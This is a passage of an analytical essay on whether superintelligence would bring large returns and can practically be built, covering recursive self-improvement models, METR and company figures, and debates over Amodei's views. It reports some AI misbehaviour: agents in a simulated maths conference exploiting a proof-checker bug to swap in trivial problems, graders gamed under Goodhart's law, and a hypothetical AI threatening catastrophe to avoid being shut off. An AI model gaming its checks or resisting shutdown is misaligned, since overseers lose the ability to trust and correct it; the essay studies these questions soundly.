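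A long proof is harder to confirm than a counterexample. Experts may need months to read it, unless someone translates it into a formal language so that a computer can verify every step. Even then, people have to confirm that the formal statement matches the announced result. A company's claims to have solved problems remain unconfirmed until one of these checks is complete.

The Jacobian result matters for the returns claim because it required no new data. Generations of mathematicians had all the information they needed and didn't find the answer, so on this question at least, a better or more tireless reasoner could do more with the same evidence. The result has had almost no effect on the rest of the world, though people who had assumed the conjecture was true will have to revise some algebra. Superhuman ability in a subject brings affordances only to the extent that people have a use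 for the subject's answers.

### The argument from an unchanged world

Some writers take this lack of effect as the main lesson of 2026. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes at length, says that superintelligence has arrived and turned out to be "kind of incremental". People had told him to expect machines that design warp drives, but he got one that writes excellent code. He invites doubters to talk for an hour with Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, then with their ten smartest friends, and to ask which is smarter.

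Smith agrees that machines are now smarter than people and that daily life has barely changed. Employment has held up, and productivity growth has been decent but not amazing. The writer Ruxandra Teslo describes a man at a conference who said that if he had seen today's AI a few years ago, he would have expected a far more transformed world and much faster economic growth. She blames bottlenecks such as governance. Sosin draws the more radical conclusion that reasoning is worth less than people thought, because it can't produce new facts.

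The obvious reply is that it is still early. Readers of Noahpinion pointed out that good models are about a year old, that factories and production lines take years to build, and that concrete still takes as long to cure as it did before. The history of earlier technologies supports them. American factory owners began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s, after they had rebuilt their factories around the motors.

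How much the unchanged world should count against the returns claim depends on what a believer expected to see by now. Suppose that someone thought the claim as likely true as false, and was certain that the world would look as it does if the claim were false. If she also thought there was a 90% chance of today's world if the claim were true, because adoption is slow, her confidence should fall from 50% to

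0.9 / (0.9 + 1) ≈ 47%

If she had expected machines to change everything within a year of passing humans, and gave today's world only a 20% chance, her confidence should fall to 17%. Sosin's argument is therefore a serious problem only for people who predicted an immediate takeoff. Believers who expect decades of delay lose little confidence, but they have largely accepted Amodei's point about the speed of the outside world.

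Machines' present abilities are also very uneven. In *Relative Superintelligence*, Pesce (2026) distinguishes "relative" superintelligence, which is superhuman in one domain, from "actual" superintelligence, which is superhuman in all of them. He thinks only the relative kind exists, and that beyond some level of ability no human can verify what a machine produces. This may limit the returns even where machines are excellent. A mathematician can use a counterexample she could never have found, because she can check it. But a health minister can check a brilliant plan for reorganizing hospitals only by trying it, and he may sensibly refuse.

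Sosin's test has a weakness, because a conversation shows only which speaker seems cleverer to the listener, and a listener has trouble telling apart two minds that are both well above his own. The test also compares the model only with individuals, which falls far short of the DeepMind standard for superintelligence.

The most important reply is that the returns claim concerns machines far more capable than existing ones. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* uses its title phrase for AI that modestly exceeds humans at almost all economically important tasks, and distinguishes this from "godlike" AI, which it says won't happen overnight if it happens at all. Today's systems arguably haven't reached even the intermediate stage, since human truck drivers and surgeons still have their jobs. Even if modestly superhuman systems barely changed the world, vastly superhuman ones could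 still transform it, just as humans transformed a world that macaques and chimpanzees had barely changed.

That reply is correct but a little too convenient, because anyone can protect the returns claim from all present evidence by saying that the important returns begin at some higher level. Believers should therefore say roughly where those returns begin and what people should see on the way there. Odds chess shows what such an account might look like, because people can watch the handicap that programs can overcome grow from a knight to a rook as the programs improve.

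The table ranks the four domains by how much difference machines' extra skill has made in each. The ranking is a judgement, because a rook, a theorem and a donation can't be measured in a common unit.

| Domain | Machines against the best people | What the extra skill has bought | What has limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Far ahead | Wins against masters without a rook in slow games, and against nearly all grandmasters with a knight for a queen in blitz | More thinking time for the human; an equally strong program on the other side |
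| Mathematics | Ahead on some famous problems | Answers that people had failed to find for decades | Slow checking of long proofs; few practical uses so far |
| Persuasion by text | Ahead at full speed, level at human speed | Over three times the canvassers' effect on small donations; about half as much again as elite debaters' effect on opinions | Fading within months; getting people to listen |
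| Forecasting | About level | First place in one open tournament and some unaudited trading profits | Unavoidable uncertainty; weakness on questions about what an action would change |

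## Whether more than human intelligence can practically be built

Chess programs show that people can build a machine far more skilled than any human at one activity. The practicality claim is about a much broader intelligence, the kind that would bring large extra power over events if the returns claim is right. Nobody has built that yet, so all the evidence about whether anyone can is indirect.

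### Four meanings of "practical"

The laws of physics allow a railway tunnel under the Bering Strait, between Russia and Alaska, and engineers could dig it with methods they already have or can foresee. Whether anyone could afford it is a harder question, because few passengers live near either end. Whether trains will run by 2050 is harder still, since that depends on wars and elections.

People use "practical" in four senses when they talk about superintelligence. They may mean that physics permits a mind far better than any human one, or that present research methods and their likely successors lead to it. They may also mean that some company or government could pay for the chips and electricity, or that somebody will have built it by a certain year. Each meaning includes the ones before it. A forecast of superintelligence by 2030 implies that it is possible, reachable and affordable,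 but someone who finds the forecast absurd may accept all three and expect superintelligence in 2070.

Timelines concern only the last meaning. RobertM's definition sets no date, but possibility in theory isn't enough to meet it, so it seems to require the two meanings in between. Practicality and timelines aren't quite separate, because hardly anyone would call a machine practical if the cheapest route to it took ten thousand years.

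### Why progress need not stop at the human level

An adult human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses roughly a fifth of the energy that a resting body burns. A bigger brain would have made childbirth more dangerous and hunger more likely, so natural selection worked against larger brains for reasons unrelated to the limits of thought. Data centres have neither constraint, and one that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains at 20 watts each.

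Light is so much faster than nerve signals that two parts of a machine could be about 250 kilometres apart, joined by optical fibre, and still exchange signals as quickly as the two sides of a brain. Nobody yet knows how to use all the room that physics allows, since present-day chips running on a gigawatt, about the power used by 50 million human brains, can't replace 50 million people.

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that grow as computers improve. Current models already take in several books in seconds. More hardware can speed up their thinking, either by finishing each step sooner or by running more steps at once. They can hold far more in working memory than a person can. Engineers can move them to better chips, and can copy, pause or restore them with everything they have learned, so a digital surgeon's successor could start without the years of training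 a human surgeon needs. Copies can also pool their experience, even by averaging the changes that training makes to each one.

Genewein and colleagues mention in passing that pooled experience has a limit. A recording of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to decide well, because it doesn't show what caused them. Most of the six advantages concern speed, memory and numbers. They make it hard to believe that AI would stop at the human level overall, but they are weaker evidence on whether the quality of a single mind's thinking could be much better than a genius's.

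*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, adopts the working assumption that AI would keep improving after it matched the most capable people. Machines already outperform people at several tasks, and the researchers knew of no principled reason for progress to stop at human level. An assumption in a safety plan is weaker than a forecast, because planners may reasonably prepare for something they are not sure will happen.

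In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. He used "AI" for a system at the human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something prevents it.

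His second step depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't adjust the process to get a child twice as clever. Training a neural network seems extendible, because researchers can enlarge the network, use better data or change the training procedure. If they reach the human level that way, the same adjustments should take them past it.

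The third step assumes that cleverer systems are correspondingly better at designing systems. Suppose that each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last and can therefore design a successor with the same proportional gain. After 50 generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of

1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117

If each gain is half the one before, so that 10% is followed by 5% and then 2.5%, intelligence never rises more than 22% above its starting point. The conclusion therefore depends on a proportion between two quantities, which means little until someone chooses a unit of intelligence. Chalmers listed the possibility of shrinking gains among his obstacles.

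Chalmers also considered that intelligence might have a limit not far above ours, or that humans might be stuck at a level where small improvements don't lead to larger ones. AI systems might get better at designing other systems without getting better at anything else. People might also be able to build AI++ but not do so because of a disaster, a shortage of resources, reluctance or a deliberate ban. He thought the main obstacles were likely to be motivation rather than capacity. If he was right, superintelligence could be practical in the first three senses and never be built.

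### Routes beyond AGI

Chalmers could make his argument without saying which method would work. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to a system that outperforms large organizations of experts, and they expect progress on several at once.

Developers can keep adding computing power and data and building larger models. Performance has often improved with these inputs along regular curves, which makes forecasts possible. But computing power does little if the program uses it badly, so Genewein and colleagues expect that improving individual systems will take better ideas as well as more chips. If the ideas run out, developers could still run more copies. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AI workers could grow about 25-fold a year, which would turn a thousand into almost 16 million in three years.

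A second route is to improve the methods themselves. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that large pre-trained networks with a few rounds of fine-tuning are not enough even for AGI. Researchers are working on what is missing, such as the ability to keep learning after release. A complete change of method, perhaps to chips that imitate neurons more closely, is almost impossible to forecast. Anyone who thinks such a change is necessary should be less sure that superintelligence is practical in the second sense, but should not be sure that it is impractical.

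On the third route, many AGI systems form something like a company or a market, and the group as a whole has superhuman ability. Today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel, because giving each copy a different prompt specializes it only superficially.

The fourth is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make better AI systems. Genewein and colleagues compare its mechanisms with the evolution of human abilities. AI can improve the code and chips of its successors, much as genetic evolution changed our ancestors' brains. It can produce proofs, tools and worked examples for its successors to learn from, as people write textbooks. It can also divide up work and use the time saved to support more specialists. They point out that Einstein could not have found general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, no matter how good his library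 was.

### Running out of data and practice

Developers may run out of high-quality text for training later this decade, according to an estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite, because models have grown faster than the supply of human writing. Training a model carelessly on its own output can make it worse, but the game-playing program AlphaZero demonstrated a better way to use such output. At each turn, the program searches for a better move than its first guess, and training then brings its first guesses closer to the moves it found. Developers can do something similar with language models by using extra computation to produce an answer and training the next model on the result. Simulations can also provide more data as computing power grows.

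People learn from far less data than language models do. Commenters on a post at Dwarkesh, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel's site, discussed how a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. One replied that those hours build on 16 years of physical experience. Another pointed out that people would do terribly at predicting the next word of a text, the skill behind many of the comparisons. A third thought it circular to hope that inefficient learners will discover how to learn efficiently. But evolution produced the human brain through an extremely wasteful search, so that objection isn't decisive.

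More text might not help with the most important gap. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems become good at what they get to practise and that for most jobs there is nothing to practise on. Programmers left an enormous amount of their actual work online, while negotiators and company directors left mostly commentary. Reed compares training on such material to teaching AlphaZero chess from commentary instead of games. He asks how well models would program if the internet had never existed, and thinks they are in this position in most other fields.

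Reed concludes that fully automated AI research would not quickly produce general superintelligence inside a data centre. The automated researchers would need a way to tell whether a new model was better at, say, running a company. They would have only tests, and by Goodhart's law a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one programming benchmark. He does not think simulation can solve this problem, because customers reveal their preferences only when they choose between real products. He gives the example of the board game *Twilight Imperium*, for which he spends weeks making plans that are worthless a few minutes after the other players begin to move.

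Reed expects superintelligence to come from the slow work of putting AI into businesses and collecting data on what happens, and he doesn't expect the world to look normal in 50 years. His argument is therefore mostly about when superintelligence will arrive and how much warning other people would get. It is convincing against the idea that a year of isolated research could lead to mastery of everything, but it is weaker once companies run their models in millions of workplaces, because the models then get practice.

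A system that learns well enough could also start a job without the knowledge it needs and learn as it works, as new employees do. Reed answers that researchers couldn't tell which learning method was best without testing the methods on a wide range of real problems. But past experiments and legal cases already provide some of these problems. Researchers could hide the results from a system and see how quickly it learned to predict them. This would test its learning without a new deployment, but not its ability to act.

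### An objection to language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objects to the main method that developers use today. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, after another. In a formula of his that Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, cite, each token has a chance e of going wrong, and the chance that an answer of n tokens is still right is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

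If a system makes an average of one error per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being error-free, and a 10,000-token answer has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. Long tasks would then almost always fail. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer systems with a world model, a compact internal picture of how things behave that the system can use to try out plans before acting.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never repairs one, so it doesn't describe a model that runs its program, sees it fail and fixes the mistake. Even if the formula holds, halving e roughly doubles the length of task that a model can finish. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses measurements that suggest this kind of progress. They come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled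 person needs to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half of the time. By METR's figures, that length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

LeCun may still be right that world models would learn faster. But this is a disagreement about method, since the goal Goldfeder and colleagues propose is itself superhuman.

### Marking answers that nobody could have written

To improve a system, developers need to know when it has done better. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and think it could stall recursive self-improvement. People can judge work that is below their own level, and often work that is somewhat above it, but eventually the systems will produce answers that no human can judge, or produce them too fast for anyone to read.

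Automatic marking lets the work continue, but it can reward the wrong thing. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study by Davide Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents protested, tried to alert the organizers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating. A more capable group would presumably find more bugs, including some that the people in charge would never notice.

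The problem is much smaller where checking an answer is easier than producing it, as with formal proofs. Two chess programs can play each other, and the result shows which is stronger even if no grandmaster understands the moves. We should therefore expect developers to exceed human ability most in games, mathematics and programming, and to make slower progress where answers can be tested only by trying them in the real world.

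AI research is partly of the easy kind. Making a model run faster gives a clear score within minutes, whereas judging a new design may take a large and expensive training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Progress could accelerate in the narrow abilities but not in the broad ones. The paper's economic model formalizes Chalmers's worry that systems might get better at designing systems and at little else.

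### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, one of the DeepMind researchers, has proposed a deeper obstacle. Today's models learn mostly from human writing, which already divides the world into concepts such as force, gene and inflation. He hypothesizes that they can combine these concepts in new ways but can't form fundamentally new ones from raw experience. He argues that computation only manipulates symbols, and that an experiencing agent must first connect those symbols with physical reality.

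Genewein and colleagues illustrate the idea by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with no scientific knowledge from Newton's time or later. They consider it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the concept of universal gravitation. If the barrier is real, a single AI might stay near the human level, and its superhuman results would come from speed and memory.

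No person in 1650 could have reached general relativity alone either. It took thousands of people, with telescopes and laboratories, more than two centuries. A fair test would give the model's successors instruments, time and each other's results. The solution of a famous mathematical problem in 2026 doesn't settle the matter, because a counterexample to an old conjecture can be built from old concepts alone.

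Chess provides some evidence against a strict version of the barrier. AlphaZero learned only from its own games. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted ideas from it that did not appear in human play, and four leading grandmasters solved more positions after studying examples of these ideas. The program had evidently learned something new that it could teach people, without any experience of the physical world. But it could play millions of games inside a computer under known rules. A system that invents a new concept in biology has to test it on cells, which requires the slow experiments that Amodei described. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the barrier could tie the growth of intelligence to the pace of empirical science, but that large groups of AI systems might still go far beyond the human level.

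The remaining obstacles on their list include possible shortages of money and materials. Chips may also spend a growing share of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Governments may slow development after an accident or a public backlash, though competition between countries pushes the other way. Expense could make superintelligence unaffordable, while a government slowdown would mainly affect when it arrives. The last obstacle, that research gets harder as a field matures, has produced a more precise debate.

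### When AI does the research

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it need not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Progress speeds up only if the ability of the researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

A simple model makes this precise. Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do, and let E be all the research effort up to now. Suppose that

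S = Eʳ

in suitable units. To double S, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling needs the same factor again, starting from a larger total, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last one did. Now let AI do all the research on those chips. Whenever S doubles, the research also goes twice as fast. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

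times as long as the one before. If r is 2, the factor is 0.71 and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, the factor is 1.35 and progress slows down, even though the researchers keep getting faster. At exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.

If r is 2 and the first doubling takes one year, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 3.4 years. No real process grows like that, and Genewein and colleagues expect some limit to slow growth long before that point. The formula is useful for showing whether progress tends to speed up or slow down while the model holds.

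Tadepalli collects estimates of r by Ege Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill, and adds his own. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the formula, assuming that AI does all the research and that the first doubling takes one year.

| Estimate by | Field | r | Range | Each doubling compared with the last | Years to become about 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
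| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 | 21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 | 8.2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 | 6.3 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 | 5.7 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4 with no central figure. Summaries can differ even when they rely on the same study. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses Erdil and colleagues' figure for chess, where the data are best, and calls the evidence for runaway growth inconclusive. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research institute Epoch AI, draws on the same study for a figure of about 1.25 across several kinds of software.

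Four of the five ranges in the table include 1, so they don't settle whether progress would speed up or slow down. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives two reasons for further doubt. First, most estimates measure reductions in the computation needed to train a model, but the number of automated researchers depends on the computation needed to run one. Second, the data come from years when developers were also buying far more chips. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers use a lot of computation but fairly small gains when they use little. Progress that seems to come from researchers' ideas may therefore have depended on the additional chips, whereas the model assumes that the number of chips stays fixed.

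### Thorstad's argument and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that growth in machine intelligence is unlikely to accelerate for long, because good ideas become harder to find, research runs into bottlenecks, and physical limits constrain growth. He also observed that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady improvement in performance, for example in the ratings of chess programs. In his view, sustained, accelerating growth is a strong claim, and its supporters haven't provided strong enough evidence for it.

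Computer chips are the standard example of research that gets harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes about 18 times as many researchers to keep up the usual progress in chips as it did in the 1970s. That sounds bad for an intelligence explosion, but r compares two growth rates. Over roughly 43 years, an 18-fold rise is about 7% a year, while a doubling of transistor numbers every two years is about 35% a year, both in continuous growth. The ratio is

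0.35 / 0.067 ≈ 5

Research on chips got much harder, but its r, the number of times performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, was still about 5. Progress didn't explode, because chips don't do the research themselves. Since r already accounts for the difficulty of finding ideas, Thorstad's evidence counts against acceleration only if it shows that r is below 1 for AI.

Training 18 times as many scientists takes many years, but Genewein and colleagues think that a company could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Whether the improvement in chess ratings counts as slow depends on the scale, because a steady rise in points is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

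These replies don't meet Thorstad's demand for strong evidence. Nobody has observed a loop of this kind running by itself, and the estimates of r come from periods when people did most of the research. But he argues against an explosion, which the practicality claim doesn't require. At an r of 0.7, with the same assumptions as in the table, software would still become about 1,000 times as efficient in 54 years.

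Automation could also bring a large burst of progress without a runaway loop. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, a blog post, reports an Alignment Forum calculation that assumes r is 0.7 and the number of chips stays fixed. In that calculation, the first year after full automation still brings three and a half years' worth of progress, because so many researchers start work at once.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that putting more agents on a problem brings more repetition and waste, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential. Economists include this duplication in their models, where it lowers r. The estimates come from human teams, so we don't know how much smaller r would be for a million AI agents.

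### Why more copies may not be enough

The simple model treats many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Tadepalli objects that, if this were true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He replaces the model's single quantity with two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks.

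Efficiency and capability can't make up for each other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips must cover more tasks, and the workforce doesn't grow. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, and progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1.

He gets the return on efficiency by dividing its yearly growth by that of research effort, for which he uses the growth in staff at leading AI companies:

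0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

For capability, he combines METR's data on task lengths with the spread of lengths among its tasks, and estimates that each doubling of the length models can handle would automate about 60% of the work still left to people. This gives a return of 3.45, so efficiency looks like the tighter limit. When he varied all the inputs over plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose.

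The capability figure depends on the strong assumption that research tasks differ mainly in length. A person may need only an hour to decide which of ten projects is worth a year's work, and a machine that can program for a week may still decide badly. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development computing power on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A thousand times as many researchers would have to wait for the same chips, unless they found ways to learn more from each run.

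The loop could also run for a while and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up work on only one of two necessary algorithms. The total computation needed falls quickly at first and then hardly at all, because the other algorithm accounts for nearly all of what remains. An algorithm may also be close to its maximum efficiency. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. They call this pattern a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check.

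### How strong the feedback is in 2026

METR's measurements show rapid progress on tasks in software and research. From 2019 to 2025, the length of task that the best models could handle doubled about every 196 days. Since 2023 it has grown faster, multiplying by about 6.9 each year. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better software accounts for 46% of this growth and more computing power for the rest. Under that estimate, if the supply of chips stopped growing and nothing else changed, task length would multiply by about 2.4 each year.

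The latest measurements are less certain because models have reached the limit of what the tests can measure reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that level. The tasks are also ones that METR can score, so they show little about the fields where Reed expects progress to be slow.

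Fast progress doesn't prove that AI is driving it. In a note for METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's team complain that people use "recursive self-improvement" with very different meanings. Their paper instead examines a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI's contribution would speed up progress even without more staff or chips. They measure ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that the acceleration would begin if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents launched.

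On these numbers, the loop has about three-fifths of the strength it would need to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough, and they see ample evidence that the figure has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. The reports behind the calculation are a weak point, because an engineer who writes code twice as fast doesn't necessarily do research twice as fast, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

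The developers' own figures suggest that the way they work is changing rapidly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. It also says that AI able to design its successor without help is "not inevitable" and doesn't exist yet, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Tadepalli explains that to produce such figures, the company's researchers divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had taken it over.

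OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that take a few days while people still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

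These are all companies' reports about themselves, and Anthropic used its own AI models to make the ratings. They also measure how much of the work AI does, whereas the models of self-improvement depend on how much AI speeds up the research. Claude could lead a quarter of the work and still speed up research only slightly if people spent the time they saved checking that work.

Outsiders could learn much more from figures that the companies already have or could collect. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff and different uses of computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Tadepalli's simulations suggest that the rate of algorithmic improvement matters most. Knowing its true value would remove 45% of his uncertainty about an explosion, compared with 24% for all his other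 inputs together.

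## What the belief commits a person to, and how to tell who holds it

Anyone who accepts both parts of the claim thinks people could build a system with far more power over events than any person or human organization has. They have to plan differently from someone who accepts only one part, but the belief commits them to less than its supporters and critics often assume.

### What follows from it

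A believer can't use the pace of human research to predict when a technology will arrive. Suppose that people working alone would need another 80 years to build a cheap fusion reactor. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 40% chance of arriving within 30 years, and would then have a 50% chance of producing the reactor within another ten, should put the chance of having one within 40 years at about 20%. A believer may put the 50% lower, because the definition doesn't specify how quickly the benefits come, but needs a specific reason to put it near zero, such as a minimum construction time.

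A believer who wants AI to stop short of a dangerous level also needs a plan for stopping. A company might want a system clever enough to cure diseases but not powerful enough to overpower everybody. If researchers can keep adding intelligence, and power keeps growing steeply with it, the technology won't stop at that level by itself. The company has to know roughly where the danger begins and approach it in small enough steps. Suppose the danger begins at 100 on some scale, the company's tests are accurate to within 10 points, and each new model improves by 15. A model that scores 75 might really be at 85, so its successor might be at 100. The company would have to stop at 75, even though its tests still showed a margin of 25 points.

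Its competitors would have to stop too. RobertM has suggested that British law could require each leading AI company to host a team from the UK AI Security Institute. The teams would publish how the companies divide their computing power and which techniques they use. He thinks that if the companies all want to slow down, they may need little more than common knowledge of such facts.

This kind of planning makes sense even for someone who expects AI systems to do exactly what their owners ask, because an owner could misuse the systems' power.

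### What does not follow from it

A person can believe in superintelligence without expecting it by a particular date or thinking it would have bad goals. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei criticizes a common argument that it would have bad goals, which is that a system trained on many tasks will learn to seek power because power helps with almost any task. He objects that this assumes the system single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text. He still worries that a model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or conclude that it is playing a video game that it wins by exterminating humanity.

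Someone can accept the two-part claim and agree with Amodei about all of this. RobertM is more pessimistic, and has written that people would not survive a superintelligence pursuing some goal unless it explicitly wanted them to survive. That claim is about the superintelligence's goals and needs a separate argument.

Nor does the belief imply that one system would dominate the rest. That depends largely on how quickly the leader pulls away. If effective computing power doubles every D months and the leading company is L months ahead, it has

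2^(L/D)

times as much as the runner-up. A two-month lead is worth a factor of 1.4 if doubling takes four months, but a factor of about 400 if doubling takes a week. A believer could expect either.

Disaster is not certain on this view either. Harlan Stewart works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky has long warned about superintelligence. In *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, an interview with Liron Shapira, Stewart puts the chance that superintelligent AI will kill everyone at 60% to 90%. For a system built tomorrow with current methods, he puts the chance of disaster at probably over 90%. His optimism comes mostly from the possibility that people won't build it, and he says he would just relax if he thought doom was inevitable.

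### RobertM's evidence about Amodei

It is hard to tell from someone's public statements whether they hold the belief. When RobertM wrote a post inferring what Dario Amodei thinks, many commenters disputed the inference. RobertM admitted that the post wasn't very well written, but thought its headline was true and its evidence "quite strong in a bayesian sense".

RobertM's evidence begins with a meeting on 27 October 2013, when Amodei was a postdoctoral biophysicist at Stanford. He, Karnofsky and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science, questioned Yudkowsky and MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, about the institute's strategy. RobertM concedes that the transcript of the meeting as a whole doesn't strongly support his claim, but he thinks one remark shows that Amodei had a different concept of superintelligence in mind.

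Several remarks in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) could be read that way. When the group discussed an AI that only answers questions, Amodei said people could always shut it off. Yudkowsky imagined the AI warning that if they did, nanobots would consume the Earth in 19 years. Amodei replied that they should shut it off anyway. Someone who expects a superintelligence to talk people into almost anything would be reluctant to rely on an off switch. But Amodei added that people would need very high confidence in the AI's concepts, values and honesty before they believed such a warning, so he was not naive about manipulation.

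He also suggested that many systems capable of ending the world might fail first because they misunderstood it, perhaps after training inside a game. This is weak evidence that he thought dangerous systems would be hard to build, but we can learn little from it about how powerful he thought a working one would be.

Amodei's comments on nanocomputers, or tiny computers, bear more directly on the returns claim. He dismissed the worry about them, partly because erasing a bit always gives off some heat. Yudkowsky pointed to reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits. Amodei answered that making much faster computers would require inventing both technologies at the same time, and that existing work on reversible computing hadn't convinced him. RobertM thinks a vastly smarter mind could develop strong nanotechnology within a couple of decades, so this is some evidence that Amodei expected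 less from such a mind, though only for one technology. In the same conversation, Amodei remarked that a hostile AI might "win so quickly" that it would never need to understand human fulfilment, so he could imagine a machine with overwhelming power.

MIRI (2014) also published a list, approved by all the participants, of twelve disagreements from the meeting. Amodei appears in six of them. For example, he and Steinhardt found it implausible that an AI would maximize smiles instead of happiness and so fill the universe with smiling faces. None of the six concerns how much power superhuman intelligence would bring or whether people can build it. MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript, which weakens any argument that depends on how Amodei worded a single sentence.

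*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is even weaker evidence. Amodei and his five co-authors discussed practical problems such as stopping a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase or cheating to earn its reward. They wrote that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents, and that doing so might lead to needless speculation. RobertM finds the paper suggestive but acknowledges that it was an academic publication. Someone who fully accepted the two-part claim might have written the same thing to interest other machine-learning researchers in safety.

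In 2017 Amodei spoke on a panel at Effective Altruism Global, a conference about how to do the most good. He said that AI might not have to learn all of human morality. He thought it sounded really hard to build a "sovereign" that decides how to organize society, and that it might be enough to build systems that perform particular engineering tasks. RobertM concluded that someone who shared RobertM's concept might have made some of these remarks, but that they did not sound like they came from someone who had asked how to reach a safe level and stop there, without crossing a dangerous threshold or letting anyone else cross it.

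This is better evidence than the 2016 paper because it concerns what Amodei wanted AI to be used for. But it is much stronger evidence about his plans than about his view of the returns claim, because a person might prefer limited tools precisely because he thinks an unlimited system would be too powerful.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is the strongest text for RobertM's case on the returns claim, since Amodei writes there that the returns to intelligence decrease. It barely supports RobertM on practicality. One reader complained that Amodei seems to assume 5 to 10 years in which AI systems are only a bit smarter than the smartest humans, without explaining why progress would stop there. Amodei does expect further progress, but he thinks the extra intelligence will matter less.

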